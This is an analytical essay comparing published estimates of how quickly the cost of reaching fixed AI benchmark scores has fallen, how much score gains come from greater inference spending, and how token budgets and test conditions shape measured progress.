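| GPT-4, 86% | MMLU | 16-fold |
| GPT-4, 67% | HumanEval | 37-fold |
| GPT-4, 33% | GPQA Diamond | 40-fold |
| GPT-4, rating of 1,186 | Chatbot Arena (people choose between two chatbots' answers) | 76-fold |
| GPT-4o, 53% | GPQA Diamond | 900-fold |

The four GPT-4 series start with the same model on the same day at $37.50, yet their rates range from 16-fold to 76-fold. By the end of July 2024, matching GPT-4 cost $0.10 on HumanEval but $2.19 on MMLU. The price of "GPT-4-level performance" depended on the test, because the cheap models that matched GPT-4 on one test fell short on another. Perhaps a small model can learn to solve short programming problems but can't hold as many facts as a large one.

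The 900-fold rate depends heavily on Phi-4's score. The rate comes from a series of only four models, released between May and December 2024: GPT-4o at $7.50, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $6.00, Gemini 1.5 Pro at $2.19 and Phi-4 at $0.12. Phi-4 scored 53%, exactly the threshold, on a test with a standard error of three points. If it had scored one point less, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash would have taken its place at the end of the series, and the rate would have been about 150-fold.

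Cottier and colleagues also found that prices fell faster later on. When they excluded prices from before January 2024, the median rate of decline rose from 50-fold to 200-fold a year. The rates rose even for scores that models had reached before 2024, which Cottier and colleagues took as a sign of a general acceleration. That interpretation is reasonable, but some of the increase may be noise, because each cheap model has more influence on the slope when the series is shorter.

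They excluded reasoning models because those models use so many more tokens that comparing token prices would be misleading. For the remaining models, they checked six of the token-price trends against the cost of running the benchmark. Prices and running costs fell at similar rates. The largest gap was at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level on GPQA Diamond, where the token price fell 400-fold a year and the running cost 200-fold. The rates are therefore fairly reliable for non-reasoning models of that period, but they can't be applied to later years, when reasoning models set the records.

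Cottier and colleagues also warn that developers may train on benchmark questions, accidentally or deliberately, and that tuning models to benchmarks seems to have become more common since 2024. A small model that has seen similar questions can match GPT-4's score without being as useful. When that happens, the price of reaching a given score falls faster than the price of the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

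### The cost of a whole benchmark

With reasoning models, the price per token and the cost of reaching a given score can move in opposite directions. In an example from Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*, o4-mini needed some 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed only about 5 million in December. The cost fell roughly threefold, much less than the number of tokens, because GPT-5.2's price per token is higher. A threefold fall in eight months is about fivefold a year, at the lower end of the essay's very rough general trend of 5- to 10-fold.

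Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running the benchmark from the start. They recovered past token prices from the Internet Archive's copies of Artificial Analysis's website, from April 2024 to November 2025, taking the lowest price any provider charged for each model. They multiplied these prices by the number of tokens each model used in Epoch's tests. Where Epoch had run a benchmark several times, they divided the result by the number of runs.

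Their dataset covers GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software) and a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest. They entered a model again as a new observation when its price changed, so 93 models yielded 138 observations on GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench Verified had only 21 observations, from 19 models. They dropped prices of zero, which they took to be promotions, and price rises, which occurred mostly when cheap providers stopped offering an old model.

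Gundlach and colleagues left cached (repeated) input out of their GPQA Diamond costs because it was too small a part of the total to matter. They included it for SWE-bench Verified, where it makes up a large share of the cost, but used current cache prices because they had no archive of past ones. This adds some error to the SWE-bench Verified results, for which they also had the least data.

They estimated the yearly fall with the regression of log cost on logit score and time described earlier. The regression uses more data than the threshold method. A model that scores 50% is entered at 50% and helps estimate the cost of every other score, so no result depends on whether a model just reaches a threshold.

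The main results cover only models on the frontier. Gundlach and colleagues removed every model that an earlier one dominated.

| Benchmark | Models | Observations | Fall per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | frontier | 53 | 5.3-fold | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | all | 135 | 3.8-fold | 2.1 to 6.8 |
| Mock AIME | frontier | 42 | 11.7-fold | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| Mock AIME | all | 109 | 7.0-fold | 3.7 to 13.2 |
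| SWE-bench Verified | frontier | 13 | 4.7-fold | 0.7 to 32.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | all | 21 | 1.6-fold | 0.4 to 6.9 |

At a rate of 5.3-fold a year, the cost of reaching a fixed score on GPQA Diamond halves every five months. The interval around this estimate runs from about three and a half months to just over nine. The best estimate of the annual rate for mathematics is more than twice as high, but the intervals for the two rates overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

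The estimate for SWE-bench Verified is very imprecise. The interval for frontier models runs from a cost rise of nearly 50% a year (a factor below 1) to a 32-fold fall. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the data are compatible with no progress. This is a serious gap in the evidence, because software engineering is much closer to paid work than multiple-choice science questions are.

Even the narrower intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The regression treats every observation as independent, but many of them are the same model with the same score and token count at a new price. If a model scores unusually well on GPQA Diamond by chance, the regression counts that lucky score again each time the model's price changes.

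On every benchmark, costs fell more slowly across all models than across frontier models alone. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that developers of the other models had different goals, such as speed or abilities that these benchmarks don't test. The filter may also steepen the trend by itself. A model from April 2024 had few earlier models in the data to beat, so an expensive one could pass easily, whereas a model from late 2025 had to beat all the earlier ones. The frontier estimate is still the relevant one for someone who wants the cheapest way to reach a score, but the estimate for all models better reflects how costs changed for a typical product on the market.

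Open-weight models have published parameters, so any company can host them. For those on the frontier, the same regressions gave falls in cost of 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (2.2 to 9.6) and 4.7-fold on the mock AIME (1.9 to 11.3). For all open-weight models, the falls were 1.2-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (0.6 to 2.4), a range also compatible with no fall, and 2.7-fold on the mock AIME (1.4 to 5.2).

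The rate at which the cost fell also varied with the score. Gundlach and colleagues found the cheapest models in each band of GPQA Diamond scores at each date and ran the regression separately for each band. This gave the yearly falls mentioned earlier, 31-fold for the highest band and 1.7-fold for the lowest. For scores between 40% and 60%, a straight line fitted badly because the cost dropped suddenly at one point. They suspect competition caused the drop, since open-weight models didn't show one.

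The 5.3-fold estimate is an average over scores whose costs fell at very different rates, and a sample with more high-scoring models would probably have produced a larger number. A forecaster interested in one level of ability would do better to use the rate for the nearest score band, though that rate is less certain because it is based on fewer models.

### Epoch AI's estimate of September 2026

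Emberson and Roodman cover a longer period, three years. For each of five benchmarks of mathematics, hard science and games of skill such as chess, they find the cheapest way to reach a given score at successive dates. They measure the average cost per question rather than the price per token. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises the work.

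On average, the cost of reaching a given score fell 47% a quarter, which compounds to about 13-fold a year. It fell more slowly on the games, at 39–43% a quarter (7- to 10-fold a year), and faster in mathematics, at 50–52% (16- to 19-fold). A set of benchmarks with more games would therefore have shown a slower average decline.

The cost in Roodman and Bye's example fell much faster than their average. In January 2025, an o3 model from OpenAI could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold fall by their calculation. That is about 80-fold a year, six times the average factor.

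Roodman and Bye probably corrected the 75% in this example for guessing. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* gives the threshold as 81.25%, which is the raw score someone would get, on average, by knowing 75% of the answers on a four-option test and guessing the rest. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4's 33% amounts to knowing 11% of the answers, so the threshold that Cottier and colleagues used for GPT-4 on this benchmark was very low.

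The 13-fold rate is less certain before 2023. Roodman and Bye write that it has held for the past five years, but the benchmark measurements cover only the last three. For the earlier period, they rely on what they call coarser evidence, which suggests a similar rate back to OpenAI's full release of GPT-3 in November 2021.

Roodman and Bye give no confidence interval for the 13-fold rate. They consider their numbers "reasonably representative of reality" but warn against reading them as exact, partly because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market. The rates for individual benchmarks range from 7-fold to 19-fold, which gives some idea of how much the result could change with another set of tests. This range doesn't account for errors that all five benchmarks might share, such as those caused by tuning models to do well on benchmarks.

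According to TGRT Haber's *Tarihin en hızlı ucuzlayan teknolojisi yapay zeka oldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, costs fell steadily on some tests, while on others they hardly moved for a long time and then dropped sharply. The GPT-4 series above is uneven in the same way, so the average fall of 47% a quarter is a poor estimate for any single quarter.

Where the two studies overlap, they agree fairly well. Epoch's 16- to 19-fold estimate for mathematics lies inside Gundlach and colleagues' interval for the mock AIME, and both studies' best estimates are higher for mathematics than for their other subjects. Epoch's overall estimate of 13-fold is just above the top of Gundlach and colleagues' interval for GPQA Diamond, but it averages over other benchmarks and a different period.

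Roodman and Bye also estimate that the cost of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, six times as fast as that of computation and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. These appear to be ratios of log rates. Tom's Hardware reports that battery prices fell about 100-fold between 1991 and 2024, which is a log rate of 0.14 a year. A 13-fold annual fall is a log rate of 2.56, about 18 times higher. But the periods differ greatly. The computation series covers some sixty years and ends in 2001, while the AI series covers three years early in the technology's commercial life. A fairer comparison would use the first few years of each technology.

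### Newly reached scores get cheaper fastest

The speed of the fall also depends on how long ago a system first reached the score. Roodman and Bye find that the cost drops 66% a quarter at first (75-fold a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7-fold a year). They describe the later fall as half as fast, but on a natural-log scale it is just over a third as fast, at 1.5 a year compared with 4.3. Their tentative explanation is that a company can charge a premium while it alone offers a new level of performance.

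This may account for part of the difference between score bands. Models reached the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores last, so Gundlach and colleagues observed only the early, fast phase of its cost decline. They observed the lowest band long after models had first reached it. Cottier and colleagues' series fit the same pattern. Their 900-fold rate is based on the first seven months after a record, and their 9-fold rate on the first nineteen. High scores may get cheaper faster because they are high or because they are new, and these data can't easily separate the two explanations.

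Cottier and colleagues choose thresholds in a way that emphasizes the early phase. Each series starts with a model that has just set a record, usually a company's large, expensive flagship, and the next models include small ones built to be cheap. An analyst who started a year after the record would miss the steepest part of the fall and report a lower rate for the same score.

Age can't be the whole explanation, though. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of reaching scores first achieved before 2024 fell faster after January 2024, whereas a slowdown with age would have made it fall more slowly. Something else must have sped up the fall that year, unless the result is noise from short series. Comparing scores of the same age in different years, such as two-year-old scores in 2024 and in 2026, would help separate the effect of age from that of the calendar year.

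Assuming a constant rate can make a cost forecast too high or too low. Suppose a task costs $1 when a system first reaches the required score. The table compares a steady 13-fold fall each year with a fall that slows from 75-fold to 4.7-fold a year over two years and then stays at 4.7-fold. The log rate is assumed to decline evenly over those two years.

| Time since the score was first reached | Steady 13-fold fall | Slowing fall |
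|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.7 cents | 2.7 cents |
| 2 years | 0.59 cents | 0.28 cents |
| 3 years | 0.046 cents | 0.060 cents |
| 4 years | 0.0035 cents | 0.013 cents |

The steady rate overstates the cost almost threefold after one year and understates it almost fourfold after four years. The understatement is larger if the decline in cost keeps slowing after the second year.

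## How much of the rise in scores comes from spending more?

The cost of reaching a given score has been falling, but the systems that set new records have become more expensive to run. Some of the rise in record scores therefore comes from higher spending. On GPQA Diamond, estimates of that share range from zero to almost two-thirds, depending on which models the analyst compares. When testers give successive models the same budget, the newer ones still score much higher on most benchmarks. On some benchmarks, newer models also gain more from a larger budget.

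### The trend with and without a control for cost

Gundlach and colleagues fit two regressions to the same data. The first relates scores to time alone, and the second adds the cost of running the benchmark:

logit(score) = α + β · t + error

logit(score) = α + β′ · t + γ · log(cost) + error

Here β is the yearly rise in scores when spending can vary, and β′ is the yearly rise among systems that cost the same. If later systems scored higher only because they cost more, β′ would be close to zero.

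For the 53 observations on the GPQA Diamond frontier, adding cost to the regression lowers the time coefficient from 1.30 to 0.68 logits per year. A system that starts at 50% would score 79% a year later at the first rate and 66% at the second. The coefficient falls by 48%, hence the claim that about half of the progress on this benchmark is associated with higher spending.

In a regression of this kind, the fall in the time coefficient equals γ multiplied by the yearly growth of log cost within the sample. The published coefficients are therefore enough to work out how fast costs grew. The last column below shows the result, with γ again taken as the gain per tenfold rise in cost.

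| Benchmark | Time coefficient, cost ignored | Time coefficient, cost held fixed | Part that disappears | Gain per tenfold rise in cost | Implied growth in cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 48% | 0.57 | 12-fold |
| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 19% | 0.73 | 2-fold |
| Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 15% | 1.50 | 2-fold |

Extra spending goes with the largest gains on the mock AIME, but it accounts for the smallest part of the trend there because the cost of the frontier models in that sample only doubled each year. On GPQA Diamond, spending helped much less but grew much faster. The share of progress attributed to spending therefore depends on both how much spending grew and how much it helps, so it can change from year to year even if the technology doesn't.

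The estimate of one half is also imprecise. The coefficient of 1.30 has a standard error of 0.22, so the true trend could plausibly lie between about 0.9 and 1.7. If the cost-adjusted trend is held at 0.68, adjusting for cost would remove between about a fifth and three-fifths of the trend. For SWE-bench Verified, the estimate of 19% comes from 13 observations, and the first coefficient has a standard error of 0.57, so the true share could easily be zero.

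The result changes again if the sample contains only record-setters, the models that had the highest score when they came out. (Gundlach and colleagues call these "frontier" models and call the undominated ones "Pareto" models.) GPQA Diamond had seven record-setters, and their time coefficient is 1.00 with or without the control for cost, which, taken literally, means that higher spending contributed nothing to the records.

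Seven observations are too few to support that conclusion, and the way they were selected makes an effect of cost harder to find. The sample includes a cheap model only if it beat every earlier model, so its cheap models are unusually good for their price. On the mock AIME, the five record-setters give a cost coefficient of −1.5, which would mean that spending more lowers scores. This suggests that samples this small can't measure the effect.

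Gundlach and colleagues also report that the record on GPQA Diamond rose 48% faster than the cost-adjusted trend. This figure matches the earlier one by coincidence. It compares two different samples, the record-setters, with a trend of 1.00, and the frontier models, with a cost-adjusted trend of 0.68. The cost-adjusted trend is therefore about a third slower than the record's. The same comparison gives 12% for SWE-bench Verified and 14% for the mock AIME, so the record on those benchmarks rose only slightly faster than scores at constant cost.

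For GPQA Diamond, then, the same paper supports estimates of about a half, about a third and zero for the share of the rise that comes from spending more. The estimate of about a third is probably the most useful for someone who follows record scores, because it starts from how fast the record rises and uses the larger sample to estimate the effect of cost. It still depends on the assumption that cost and score are related in the same way among record-setters as among the cheaper models.

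In a simpler check that needs no regression, Gundlach and colleagues plot the best score over time under a fixed limit on the cost of running the benchmark. On GPQA Diamond, scores under the lower limits rose more slowly than the best score at any cost, and had levelled off by the end of the data in November 2025. On the other two benchmarks, scores rose at about the same rate whatever the limit. The levelling off on GPQA Diamond may not have lasted, since in Roodman and Bye's example a model from mid-2026 matched o3's early-2025 score for $0.0004 a question.

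### Why records get more expensive while prices fall

On the three benchmarks, the cost of running the best-scoring model rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. The cost of reaching any fixed score can fall at the same time, because the record is a different score each year. In a hypothetical example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of computation falls tenfold, but the next percentage point of accuracy takes a hundred times as much computation, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

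Their GPQA Diamond coefficients lead to a similar result. The record score rises by 1.00 a year on the logit scale. With technology held fixed, a gain of that size would multiply the cost by 10^(1.00/0.57), or about 57. But a year of progress divides the cost of any given score by about 16, the higher of the two estimates given earlier. The cost of the record should therefore rise by a factor of 57/16, or about 3.6, each year. This is within the reported range, though both factors have wide margins of error.

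The most expensive runs cost far more than typical use. OpenAI spent about $3,000 a task when its o3 model set a record on the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI in December 2024. Across all the models in Gundlach and colleagues' data, including those that set no records, the cost of running a benchmark stayed level or rose. Prices fell, but models became larger and reasoned at greater length, which used up the savings. For some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars.

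The regressions combine spending on larger models with spending on longer reasoning. A larger model costs more per token and longer reasoning uses more tokens, but both appear in the data only as a higher cost. More expensive models may also be better for reasons unrelated to running costs, such as better training data. Controlling for cost would then remove some progress that didn't come from spending more on answering.

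### Longer reasoning with a single model

Comparing one model with itself at several budgets avoids most of these problems. *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (Ord, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data on two Anthropic models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a reasoning model that testers had run with several token budgets. Ord assumes that Anthropic made it by further training the other model, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

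Ord fits a line to the reasoning model's scores against the logarithm of the tokens it used, then uses the line to estimate its score at the older model's token count. The difference between that score and the older model's score is the gain from training when both models use the same number of tokens. The rest of the reasoning model's gain comes from reasoning for longer.

| Benchmark | Total gain (points) | At equal length | From longer reasoning | Due to longer reasoning |
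|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard contest problems) | 34 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest reasoning used 30 times as many tokens as the older model's answers, so it cost about 30 times as much. On GPQA Diamond, it used more than ten times as many. Ho and Berg, two researchers at Epoch AI, had earlier suggested that training and longer reasoning contributed equally to the gains, but they assumed that the new model with reasoning switched off used no more tokens than the old one. Its visible working was about twice as long, and Ord corrects for this.

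A straight line can't fit scores well near 0% or 100%, and Ord concedes that this inflates the figure for the mock AIME, where the older model scored very low. He reports that longer reasoning still accounts for most of the gain when he uses an S-shaped curve instead.

The order of the two steps matters more. Ord credits training only with the gain it produces at the older model's reasoning length, but he also writes that training taught the model to use much longer reasoning productively. If the older model had gained little from 30 times as many tokens, an analyst who lengthened the reasoning before adding the training would credit nearly all of the gain to training. The gain depended on combining longer reasoning with training, so no single percentage describes the contribution of either.

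Ord's 92% for the mock AIME and the 15% from the regressions come from different comparisons. Ord compares two models at a moment when spending jumped sharply, while the regressions cover 19 months in which the cost of frontier models on that test only doubled each year. The arrival of reasoning models may have caused a one-time jump in spending, after which developers found ways to get the same results with fewer tokens or at lower prices. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers during training, raised scores in mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of using the model. To test this, Ord would need models from successive generations of reasoning training, and he notes that outsiders can't separate the effect of that training from other improvements.

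Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* raises a different objection, about what should count as spending more. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and an agent does a one-hour job for $1. If the next agent does a ten-hour job for $10, spending per job has risen tenfold, but the agent still costs 1% as much as the person, and developers could repeat that step many times. If the next agent instead costs $50 for a one-hour job that the first agent couldn't finish, its cost can double only once more before a person is cheaper. Redwood Research would call only the second case inference scaling.

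Ord's benchmarks are fixed sets of questions, so the human cost of answering them stays the same, and a 30-fold rise in tokens is a real rise relative to that cost. The objection therefore doesn't change his figures, but it does limit what they imply for longer jobs. The post's claim that most progress in 2025 came without costs rising relative to human costs is an informed guess, and its charts use invented data.

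AISI provides some evidence by comparing the fewest tokens any agent needed to solve a task with the time a skilled person would take. Across 211 software tasks and 78 hacking tasks, tokens rose roughly in proportion to human time, as Redwood Research expected. The exact relationship is less certain. AISI reports a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, where 1 means exact proportion, but it also gives thousands of tokens for a one-minute task and millions for a one-hour task, a far larger increase than the 60-fold increase in time.

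### Successive models with the same budget

Controlled experiments can hold the test conditions fixed while the model changes. McFadyen and colleagues at AISI tested three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4), all released between May 2025 and March 2026. Every model used the same software and instructions on five benchmarks, and could reconsider and resubmit its answer up to 999 times. When a run became too long for the model to read at once, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary.

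Each model made ten attempts at every task. In five, it received feedback after each submission on whether the answer was correct, and in the other five it received only confirmation that the software had saved the answer. McFadyen and colleagues also reused AISI's earlier results from two hacking tests, one covering ten models and the other five. Models in those tests always received feedback on whether they had succeeded.

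The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget in common use and the largest budget in the experiment. The budgets differ widely, so the last column converts each gain to points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
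| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores appear to rise only slightly in points, but the budget rose by only 37%. Relative to that budget increase, they rose nearly as much as FrontierMath scores, and all six models were still improving at the budget limit. HealthBench scores hardly rose, even with a budget more than 600 times the usual one.

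These are averages, and the gains vary widely between models. The margins McFadyen and colleagues give for FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, ±11.0 and ±10.4 points, are almost as large as the gains. The FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems, so a gain of 11.7 points is between one and two problems.

With the same token budget, newer models still did better than older ones on most of the tests. McFadyen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model beats every older one and 0 if release date makes no difference. At the largest budget, the correlation was 0.94 for AISI's short hacking tasks, 0.87 for both TerminalBench and FrontierMath, and 0.73 for Humanity's Last Exam. It was weaker for SWE-Bench Pro, at 0.41, and close to zero for HealthBench. Higher token use can't explain these gains, although some newer models cost more per token.

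Newer models also gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the hacking tasks, once they had begun to solve tasks. The other three benchmarks showed no clear trend. Where newer models gain more from extra tokens, the measured progress between models is greater at a large token budget than at a small one.

AISI's hacking tests show how large this effect can be. AISI estimates the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, that length was about two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. At the smaller budget, it had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. The sevenfold increase from using 20 times as many tokens is 2.8 doublings, which equals about 13 months of progress at the smaller budget.

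Feedback also affects how much a larger budget raises scores. McFadyen and colleagues found that the larger budget raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points when models learned whether their answers were right and by 8.3 points when they didn't. Repeated submissions added 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. The benefit of feedback was smaller but statistically clear on SWE-Bench Pro, and the other three benchmarks showed none. A programmer with a test suite can easily supply such feedback, but someone asking an unanswered research question usually can't.

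Even in the runs without feedback, the scoring was more lenient than ordinary use, because a model received credit if any of its submissions was correct, including one it later replaced with a wrong answer. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then made it worse. The high-budget scores therefore show what a user could get with a good way of choosing among answers.

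### New tasks or fewer tokens?

McFadyen and colleagues attribute most of the gains to reach (solving new tasks) and reliability (solving tasks more consistently) rather than to using fewer tokens. For a task of average difficulty, the estimated changes between the oldest and the newest model are uneven.

| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Output tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
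| Short hacking tasks | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench Hard | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10 | −19% |

The token savings are larger than the headline conclusion suggests. On the hacking tasks, the newest model needed a quarter of the tokens that the oldest one did a year earlier. On the tasks that every model could solve, the saving was still 60%. Percentage-point gains in reach can't be compared directly with percentage savings in tokens, so the claim about "most of the gains" is based mainly on how many benchmarks showed each kind of improvement.

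In *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, Folkerts, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested agents on multi-step attacks against simulated computer networks. They think newer models have probably improved in both token efficiency and specialist skill. They infer better token efficiency from the steeper early part of newer models' performance curves, and deeper specialist skill from whether a curve levels off or keeps rising.

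The two papers' findings conflict less than the quotations suggest, because hacking is also where McFadyen and colleagues found the largest token savings. Their method, counting the tokens used in successful runs, is the better test of efficiency. A curve averaged over many runs gets steeper if a model uses fewer tokens per success, but also if it succeeds more often with the same number of tokens, and only the token count can separate the two. They couldn't apply this method to the network attack in their data, a single long exercise called The Last Ones, so the evidence for efficiency on long attacks rests on the shape of the curves.

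The choice of benchmark therefore affects the answer. A study restricted to mathematics would find mainly greater reach and reliability, while a study of hacking would also find large reductions in token use. AISI also reports that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite.

### What a budget cap hides

A test with a budget cap records a failure whenever an agent runs out of tokens, even if it would have succeeded with more. This affects long tasks most, because they need the most tokens. The Last Ones is a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI found that no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every model would have failed to complete it in a test capped at 10 million.

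AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (2026), written with the security company Irregular, reports that models solved about 8% of AISI's hacking tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Models released before November 2025 gained less from the extra budget than those released that month. Success rose by about the same number of points with each doubling of the budget, so each gain took twice as many extra tokens as the last. The comparison used a limited set of tasks, and AISI cautions that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely.

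A low cap can also make progress look slower if newer models gain more from large budgets, because it then reduces their scores more than those of older models. For models released over the past year, AISI's estimated trend in the length of hacking tasks that models can complete is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A difference of that size would shorten a doubling time of four months to two and a half.

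When testers raise the token cap over time, scores overstate how much the models have improved, because some of the gain comes from the larger budget. Epoch AI's usual budget for FrontierMath rose from 100,000 tokens in early 2025 to 1 million by November. A chart of record scores over that period reflects both better models and a tenfold larger budget. Readers often can't correct for such changes, because many sources don't include the limits. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources of benchmark results and found no token budget reported in 42 and no cost limit reported in 57.

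A time limit can greatly change one model's score on the same tasks. In *AutoDataBench* (2026), agents write new test tasks that must be neither too easy nor too hard for another model. An agent built on Kimi K3 scored 0.184 with 45 minutes and 0.541 with 180 minutes. It needed the extra time to run the other model on its drafts and adjust their difficulty, which it could not do by reasoning alone. Its score rose most on the type of task where it had done worst with 45 minutes, so the shorter limit had also given a misleading picture of its weaknesses.

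A curve that levels off shows that one way of spending more has stopped raising scores, but another way may still raise them. On HealthBench, a single run stopped improving within the usual budget. But when McFadyen and colleagues split the same total number of tokens among ten separate runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, the success rate rose from 50% to 78%. On Humanity's Last Exam it rose from 42% to 61%, while on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro it rose by only about three points.

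Part of the HealthBench gain may come from grading errors. A language model graded the answers, and its scores often differed from those of stronger graders. Taking the best of ten runs favours the errors that raise a score. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out because they go in both directions equally often, but that argument applies to an average score rather than the best of ten. The result for Humanity's Last Exam is more reliable, since the grader there almost never accepted a wrong answer.

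The gains from larger token budgets eventually shrink. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) follows four agent systems on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. It rates solutions on the Elo scale used in chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one in a direct comparison. An agent that makes independent attempts and keeps the best one gains exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten times as many attempts wins ten times out of eleven. The agents kept improving throughout the range, but the gain per tenfold increase peaked early and then shrank. Elo ratings have no upper limit, so the slowdown doesn't show at what score the agents would stop improving.

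Testing with a large enough budget to find that score is affordable for one run but expensive for a whole benchmark. AISI's hacking runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average and never more than $60, but a reliable estimate needs many tasks and several runs of each. Irregular suggests tracking the cost per success, in effect the cost-of-pass, at different budgets. This cost is high at small budgets because few runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for a buyer, but a tester who stops there will miss the tasks that the system can solve only with a larger budget.

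## Why do published rates of decline differ so widely?

Published rates for the fall in AI prices run from 7% a year to 900-fold a year. Most of the gap arises because analysts measured different things. They chose different scores, dates and models, and some priced tokens while others priced finished tasks. Changing the statistical method can also triple the rate obtained from a single dataset.

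### The rates in one unit

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports the lowest rate, using price indices of the sort that statistical agencies use. It also cites Guido Appenzeller of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, who estimated a tenfold yearly fall, and an OECD index that covers more than text models.

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, used records from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to hundreds of models. They found that the price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about 1,000-fold, or 17-fold a year over the 29 months of their price data. Stanford's AI Index, quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*, reports that the price of matching GPT-3.5 fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens in 23 months. The table also includes data from WeirdML, a benchmark of 19 unusual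 machine-learning tasks that models solve by writing code.

| Source | What it prices | Period | Fall per year | Log rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | each model's own token price | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.07-fold | 0.07 |
| Zhu | tokens at constant capability | Jan 2025 – Jul 2026 | 1.7-fold (1.1 to 2.4) | 0.51 |
| OECD | AI models at constant quality | Mar 2023 – Jan 2025 | 2.4-fold | 0.88 |
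| Gundlach and colleagues | a GPQA Diamond score | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 5.3-fold (2.4 to 11.5) | 1.67 |
| Appenzeller | tokens at equal performance | up to 2024 | 10-fold | 2.30 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | a mock AIME score | Apr 2024 – Nov 2025 | 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) | 2.46 |
| Emberson and Roodman | a score on five benchmarks | 2023 – 2026 | 13-fold | 2.56 |
| Demirer and colleagues | tokens at the best level of 2023 | Jul 2023 – Dec 2025 | about 17-fold | 2.9 |
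| Stanford AI Index | tokens at GPT-3.5's level | Nov 2022 – Oct 2024 | 19-fold | 2.95 |
| WeirdML data | a WeirdML score | 2023 – 2025 | 33- to 146-fold | 3.5 to 5.0 |
| Cottier and colleagues | tokens at a fixed score | 2023 – early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold, median 50 | 2.2 to 6.8 |

The ranges in brackets are 95% intervals for Zhu and 90% intervals for Gundlach and colleagues.

Some analysts processed the same data in two ways, which shows how much one choice alone can change the result. In the next table, a difference of 0.69 in the log rate means one yearly factor is twice the other.

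| Choice | Slower result | Faster result | Difference in log rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score level on GPQA Diamond | 1.7-fold (lowest band) | 31-fold (highest band) | 2.90 |
| Start date, token prices | 50-fold (from 2023) | 200-fold (from 2024) | 1.39 |
| Direction of the regression, GPQA Diamond | 5.3-fold (predicting cost) | 16-fold (predicting the score) | 1.08 |
| Unit, at Claude 3.5 Sonnet's level | 200-fold (running cost) | 400-fold (token price) | 0.69 |
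| Benchmarks behind Zhu's capability scale | 1.5-fold (six suspect ones dropped) | 2.4-fold (all kept) | 0.51 |
| Type of price index | 1.07-fold (each model's own price) | 1.7-fold (constant capability) | 0.44 |
| Models included, GPQA Diamond | 3.8-fold (all) | 5.3-fold (frontier only) | 0.34 |

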